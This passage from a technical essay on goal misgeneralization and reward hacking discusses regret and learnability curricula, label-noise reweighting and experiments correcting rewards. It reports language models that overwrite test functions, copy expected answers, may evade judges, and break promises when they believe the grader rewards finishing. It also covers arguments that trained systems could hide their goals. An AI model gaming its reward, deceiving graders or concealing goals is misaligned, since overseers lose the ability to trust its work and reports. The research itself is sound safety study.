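| Cheese walled off | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Cheese elsewhere and reachable | 0.98 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |

The walled-off maze and the distinguishing maze have equally high loss but different regret. Loss and regret differ because the best achievable result varies between mazes, as it does between groups in group DRO when some are noisier than others.

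In these experiments, the random walls make about 18% of the mazes with cheese in the corner unsolvable, and 7% of the others. When distinguishing mazes are rare, an error set in the style of Just Train Twice would therefore consist mostly of unsolvable mazes, from which the agent can learn nothing.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested selecting levels by low return, using level replay and two versions of ACCEL. In Cheese in the Corner, unsolvable mazes made up about 80% of the buffer for most training mixtures. The resulting agents did badly even in ordinary mazes, probably because they almost never received a reward during training. The regret-based methods, by contrast, quickly removed unsolvable mazes from their buffers.

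The error in predicting returns is another possible signal. Many agents include a critic, a network that predicts the return from each situation, and the original version of level replay favoured levels where the critic's predictions were furthest off. Jiang and colleagues point out that this error does not generally correspond to regret. If a mouse always misses the cheese in a maze and its critic correctly predicts a return of zero, the prediction error is zero but the regret is almost 1.

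The critic may also have learned a proxy. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues found that the critic predicted high returns at the end of the level whether or not a coin was there. One popular score, positive value loss, counts only outcomes better than the critic predicted. The score could therefore be low on a level where the critic predicts a reward at the end but the agent gets nothing.

Another alternative, called learnability, is p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in a level. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses it, citing earlier evidence that common regret estimates correlate poorly with learnability. The two scores differ most where the agent nearly always fails. If success is worth 1 and the agent reaches the cheese in 1% of attempts at a solvable maze, regret is about 0.99 but learnability is about 0.01.

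Selecting by regret finds the mazes where the proxy conflicts with the true goal, but as with rare tasks in language-model training, the agent learns little from them until it reaches the reward. Selecting by learnability favours mazes where the agent already succeeds about half the time, which gives a stronger signal but may leave out mazes where the agent always follows the proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had yet studied learnability as a remedy for goal misgeneralization.

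Regret also does not measure harm. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, argue that comparing an agent with the best possible one cannot separate disappointing results from disastrous ones. They propose first comparing it with what would happen if nobody deployed an agent. Suppose that in one situation the best possible value is 1.0 and the value without an agent is 0.1. An agent that achieves 0.2 has a regret of 0.8 but has done some good. In a second situation, the best possible value and the value without an agent are both 0.5, and the agent achieves −0.2. Its regret is 0.7, so a program that selects by regret would train on the first situation before the second, even though the agent did harm only in the second.

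## When the rare cases carry the wrong label or the wrong reward

Extra weight makes a rare example more influential whether or not its label is correct. This is a particular problem for methods that choose examples by their loss. A mislabelled example has a high loss, much as a rare one does, because the model's answer differs from the recorded answer.

### Mislabelled examples in the upweighted set

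Suppose a training set has 10,000 bird pictures. In 9,800 of them, the bird, the background and the label all agree. Another 100 have a misleading background but the correct label. In the last 100, the bird and the background agree but the label is wrong. A first model that relies on the background disagrees with the labels in both sets of 100. An error set like the one in Just Train Twice would contain these 200 pictures, half of them with wrong labels.

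With an upweighting factor of 100, the mislabelled pictures would count as 10,000, slightly more than the 9,800 correctly labelled pictures that resemble them. Unless the second model memorised individual pictures, it would fit the weighted data best by giving the wrong answer for ordinary birds. A smaller factor avoids this but also gives less weight to the 100 useful pictures.

As label noise increases, mislabelled images make up more of the error set. If 10% of the labels in Waterbirds were flipped at random, a model that classified images purely by background would get about 216 correctly labelled minority images and 456 mislabelled majority images wrong, so two thirds of its error set would be noise. With 30% of labels flipped, that share would rise to 89%. The error set would also miss every mislabelled minority image, because the wrong label matches the background.

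Group DRO has a similar problem if its groups come from the recorded labels. With 10% of labels flipped, the group recorded as waterbirds on land would contain about 50 waterbirds and 350 landbirds.

### Weighting by similarity to clean examples

*Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* presents POTER, a method that chooses weights by comparing the training images with a reference set of validation images that have correct labels and known groups. It does not use the loss to choose weights. For Waterbirds, the reference set contains only minority images.

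Optimal transport is the cheapest way of moving one collection of points onto another. Here the points are the features that a pretrained network computes for each image, and the cost of a move is the squared distance between them. POTER matches training images only with reference images that have the same label. The calculation gives each training image a number f_i, which measures how much the total cost would rise if that image had more weight. The image's weight in training is then proportional to

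e^(−f_i / τ)

where τ controls how unequal the weights are. An image labelled "waterbird" gets a large weight if it resembles the reference images of waterbirds on land. A waterbird on open water gets a small weight because its background is different. So does a landbird mislabelled as a waterbird, because the bird is different. On the ordinary training set, the two minority groups end up with about 36% of the total weight, compared with 5% of the images.

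| Dataset | Method | No added noise | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Group DRO | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| Waterbirds | AFR | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| Waterbirds | KNN-RAD | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
| Waterbirds | POTER | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |
| CelebA | Group DRO | 89.3 | 66.9 | 59.5 | 54.8 |
| CelebA | AFR | 80.9 | 69.4 | 67.7 | 58.8 |
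| CelebA | KNN-RAD | 83.9 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 70.2 |
| CelebA | POTER | 90.4 | 87.6 | 82.8 | 78.2 |

*Worst-group test accuracy in percent.*

KNN-RAD, an earlier method for noisy labels, corrects each label by comparing it with the labels of similar images, then refits the last layer. It works much less well when the noise is concentrated in the minority groups. With 60% of minority labels flipped, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 7.5%, compared with 78.3% for POTER. At that noise level, about 34 of the 56 waterbirds on land are labelled "landbird", so a typical waterbird on land has neighbours with the wrong label.

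POTER's advantage depends on its clean reference set, which for Waterbirds has 599 minority images, about two and a half times as many as the training set has. Kirichenko and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained network only on balanced validation images, and it scored higher on both datasets than POTER did at 20% label noise or more. The experiments differ in other ways, but they suggest that with so many wrong labels, a designer might do as well by ignoring the training set.

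### When the reward is wrong

In reinforcement learning, the equivalent of a wrong label is case B, in which the recorded reward favours the unintended outcome. Suppose that in every distinguishing episode, the recorded reward is 1 for the unintended behaviour and 0 for the intended one. In all other episodes, the two policies behave alike and earn the same. If distinguishing episodes make up a share α of training, the unintended policy's advantage in average return is

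α · (reward for unintended behaviour − reward for intended behaviour)

| Share of distinguishing episodes | With the recorded reward | With the corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | +0.001 | −0.001 |
| 10% | +0.1 | −0.1 |

When the rare cases carry the wrong reward, raising their share from 0.1% to 10% makes the incentive for the unintended behaviour 100 times stronger. Correcting the reward reverses the sign of that incentive, which no positive weight can do because a weight changes only its size. Once the reward is correct, the same upweighting makes the corrected incentive 100 times stronger.

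Selecting episodes by regret has the same problem, because the program calculates regret from the recorded reward. An agent that behaves as intended would have a recorded regret of 1 in every distinguishing episode. The program would select those episodes and train the agent out of the intended behaviour.

The approach of Abdel Sadek and colleagues assumes that the reward is correct in distinguishing levels. They suggest that future methods could treat the intended goal as uncertain in rare levels and encourage safe behaviour there. The assumption holds in an example from *Goal Misgeneralization*, where an agent learned to follow its partner instead of visiting coloured spheres in the right order. The agent kept following a misleading partner while its reward became increasingly negative. Because the reward was correct, more training in that situation could have helped.

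The judgement of the outcome need not be perfect. If it is right in a random share a of distinguishing episodes and reversed in the rest, the advantage of the unintended policy becomes α · (1 − 2a). With α = 10%, that advantage is −0.08 if the judge is right 90% of the time, −0.04 at 70% and zero at 50%. But an agent can learn to exploit errors that follow a pattern, such as those of a judge that overlooks long answers.

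### Experiments with corrected rewards

*Steering RL Training* tests such corrections on a language model with four billion parameters. The model earned reward for solving programming problems, but it could also write its own version of the function that ran the tests. Before training, it did or attempted this in 0.09% of answers. It learned to use the loophole within about 100 training steps, and afterwards 79% of its answers passed only its own tests. This is an example of reward hacking, or earning a high reward without doing the intended task.

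One remedy subtracted the reward for a correct solution whenever a judge flagged a hack. With a perfect judge, this reduced hacking to about zero. Another remedy, screening, removed flagged answers from the update, which is equivalent to giving them zero weight. This left 0.9% hacking. Screening did not discourage answers that solved the problem but also replaced the tests, and such answers continued to become more common. With a perfect judge, the model trained with either remedy solved more problems than one trained without the loophole.

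With a judge that was right 90% of the time, the penalty left an average of 15% hacking, because one of three runs learned the loophole. The formula above does not predict this failure because it assumes that intended behaviour always earns its reward when the judge is right. On hard programming problems, most honest attempts fail, so a few unflagged hacks can be enough for hacking to earn more reward than the average attempt.

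Less accurate judges also penalised good answers, which reduced the models' programming ability. In runs that ended in hacking, the judge's accuracy fell by about 16 points during training. The model in one of these runs wrote unusually long answers, and its judge was less accurate on them. There were too few runs to establish that the models had learned to evade their judges.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a correction carries over to other tasks. Models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but they could edit both the puzzle and the file that checked the answer. The researchers first trained models on 15,599 solutions written by a stronger model, and about 1.2% of those solutions were hacks. During later reinforcement learning, one seven-billion-parameter model came to hack in over 96% of its answers.

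They then reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 1 − p, with p between 0.25 and 0.75. Hacking in the puzzle fell below 20%, and the model kept improving at solving it. Hacking also fell on two sets of ordinary programming problems, where it took a different form, such as copying expected answers from the visible tests. Among solutions that passed those tests, the share of hacks fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCode problems.

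The original model's rate on HumanEval was 3%, so the penalty prevented about two thirds of the increase. The test covered only one model. Another language model identified the hacks, and its agreement with human reviewers was only moderate to substantial. Within the puzzle, removing the hacks from the initial 15,599 solutions worked even better, keeping hacking near zero.

Deleting bad examples is not always enough. *Correct, Don't Delete* (Epifano, 2026) fine-tuned a language model on 605 demonstrations of reward hacking mixed with harmless data. On 150 new tasks, a judge scored the model's tendency to hack at 63.5 out of 100, compared with 20.9 for the original model. Deleting 151 of the demonstrations lowered the score by only 0.2 points, while replacing the same 151 with honest answers lowered it by 21.0 points, about half of the increase from fine-tuning.

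This fits the argument about signs. Every demonstration left on such tasks after the deletion showed a hack, whereas a quarter showed the intended behaviour after the replacement. Khalifa and colleagues had removed all the hacks, so the remaining solutions used only the honest method. Epifano's result comes from three training runs and has a wide 95% interval, from 7.9 to 34.0 points. It also concerns imitation of written examples, so it may not hold for reinforcement learning.

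In a related experiment, Epifano trained a model on bad medical advice, and it then gave harmful answers to 28.5% of unrelated questions. This rate fell to 2.4% after a short round of training on corrected versions of the bad advice, and to 2.5% after training on correct answers to other medical questions. Training on general conversation left it at 14.9%. Corrections can therefore generalise beyond the examples they correct. Results from the reward-hacking model can't show whether corrections also reduce broader harmful behaviour, because every version of that model gave harmful answers to at most 1.4% of unrelated questions.

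Corrections seem less reliable when no exact test of the outcome exists. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) reports experiments in clinical counselling and creative writing, where a model trained on human preferences supplied the reward. Retraining this reward model on the hacks discovered so far did not prevent reward hacking, and its accuracy on its test set hardly changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. Penalties that the researchers updated throughout training worked better but could target only hacks the agent had already produced.

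### Why corrected rewards cannot exclude reward-seeking

Even with a perfectly corrected reward, more than one goal fits the training data. An agent might pursue the intended outcome or whatever earns reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues call the second kind of agent a reward-seeker in a 2026 study by OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. The table shows what different policies earn in a distinguishing episode from the earlier example.

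| Policy | Recorded reward | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the intended behaviour | 0 | 1 |
| Always the unintended behaviour | 1 | 0 |
| Whichever behaviour earns reward | 1 | 1 |

With the recorded reward, the reward-seeker earns more than the agent that behaves as intended. The correction removes this advantage but does not reverse it. Both agents now behave identically and have zero regret, so no corrected episode distinguishes their goals. Giving those episodes more weight does not change this, just as upweighting an empty group in Waterbirds has no effect.

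Google DeepMind (2022) describes a similar pair of hypothetical systems. One does what its designers intend, and the other has a different goal but behaves the same way during training because it knows they will penalise it for revealing that goal. Training could produce either one, even if the reward favours only intended behaviour. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) generalises the point by considering every reward function consistent with the rewards an agent received in training. The function its designers used is only one of these.

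The usual remedy for a proxy goal is to add training situations in which it conflicts with the intended goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) argue in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that this may fail against reward-seeking, because an agent that correctly anticipates the reward will do well in the new situations too.

An agent that misjudges what earns reward will sometimes earn less of it, so the two goals are not always equivalent in practice. But further training can correct the agent's beliefs about the reward without changing its goal.

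### Separating the visible score from the training signal

One way to address this is to show the agent a score that differs from the reward used in training. For example, a programming task might display a scoring script that accepts copied answers, while the training reward comes from hidden tests. An agent that pursues the displayed score would then lose reward. Such tasks are distinguishing episodes because pursuing the displayed score and solving the task earn different rewards, so giving them more weight could help.

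Some models pursue a score they can see. Højmark and colleagues studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one example, the user asked for an odd number, but the task's metadata showed that the grader rewarded even numbers. The model chose an even number.

The designer still needs a trustworthy second signal to tell hacks from correct answers. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a task in which the correct answer has twelve digits but the automatic reward checks only the last two, so a hack can earn the same reward as a correct answer. Only separate audits can distinguish the two.

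A capable agent may also learn that the displayed score is a decoy and pursue the hidden score instead. No decoy can rule out this goal, because the hidden score is the reward used for training. Højmark and colleagues found models reasoning in a similar way. One model favoured users over the stated grader because it expected the real graders to reward that choice.

To get around this, they changed what models believed about the grader without mentioning it in the task. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty. For the other, the two preferences were swapped. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

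| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended strongly on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a grader, users or company leaders. It usually identified which of the three a model had been trained to please, though the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

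This gives evidence about an agent's goal that its ordinary training behaviour cannot provide. Training on the same situations would be less conclusive, because an agent that lost reward by acting on a false belief might stop pursuing reward or might only learn that the belief was false.

### Which goal training favours

When two goals fit the data equally well, which one the model learns depends on the training method's inductive bias, meaning its tendency to find some solutions more readily than others. Researchers disagree about which goal this bias favours.

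Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that reward-seeking is plausible because it is a simple goal that works across many training tasks. It adds related goals, such as having each action reinforced or being deployed. *"Behaviorist" RL Reward Functions Lead to Scheming* makes a similar argument about rewards based on observed behaviour, on the grounds that reinforcement learning tends to produce systems that get high scores by whatever means the reward allows.

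The opposing argument is that other goals may be easier to learn than reward, because reward is an abstract concept, distant from what an agent observes. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and that this computation need not involve thinking about reward. *2025-era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* defends this view against the evidence from recent language models. A commenter on that essay agreed that current models are not pure reward optimisers, but thought reinforcement learning could still make more capable systems partly reward-seeking.

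If Turner is right, the reasoning that leads to a good outcome matters as well as the outcome. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, a study he mentored, tested this with programming problems that each included an incorrect test. The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if that meant cheating. They then trained the model on only its honest solutions, with the instruction to cheat removed. Afterwards, it cheated more often than before on new problems of the same kind.

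The reasoning mentioned the tests in half of the honest solutions and identified the incorrect test in a fifth. Training on this reasoning may have made the model consider cheating more often, but the researchers did not test that explanation by training a model on the answers alone. The effect also depended on the starting model. GPT-4.1, which already cheated often, cheated less after training on the same solutions. The researchers think this mechanism almost certainly does not explain reward hacking in leading models.

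The rise in reward-seeking during o3's training supports the other side, but it has two possible explanations. Reinforcement learning may favour reward-seeking even when every reward is correct, or some of o3's training tasks may have contained loopholes that rewarded it directly, as in case B. Loopholes seem to make the problem worse. In a test of programming style, Højmark and colleagues found that changing a model's beliefs about the grader shifted its choices by 33 percentage points on average before the model was trained to hack, and by 86 points afterwards. Repeating the test on a model trained for as long with corrected rewards would help to separate the two explanations.
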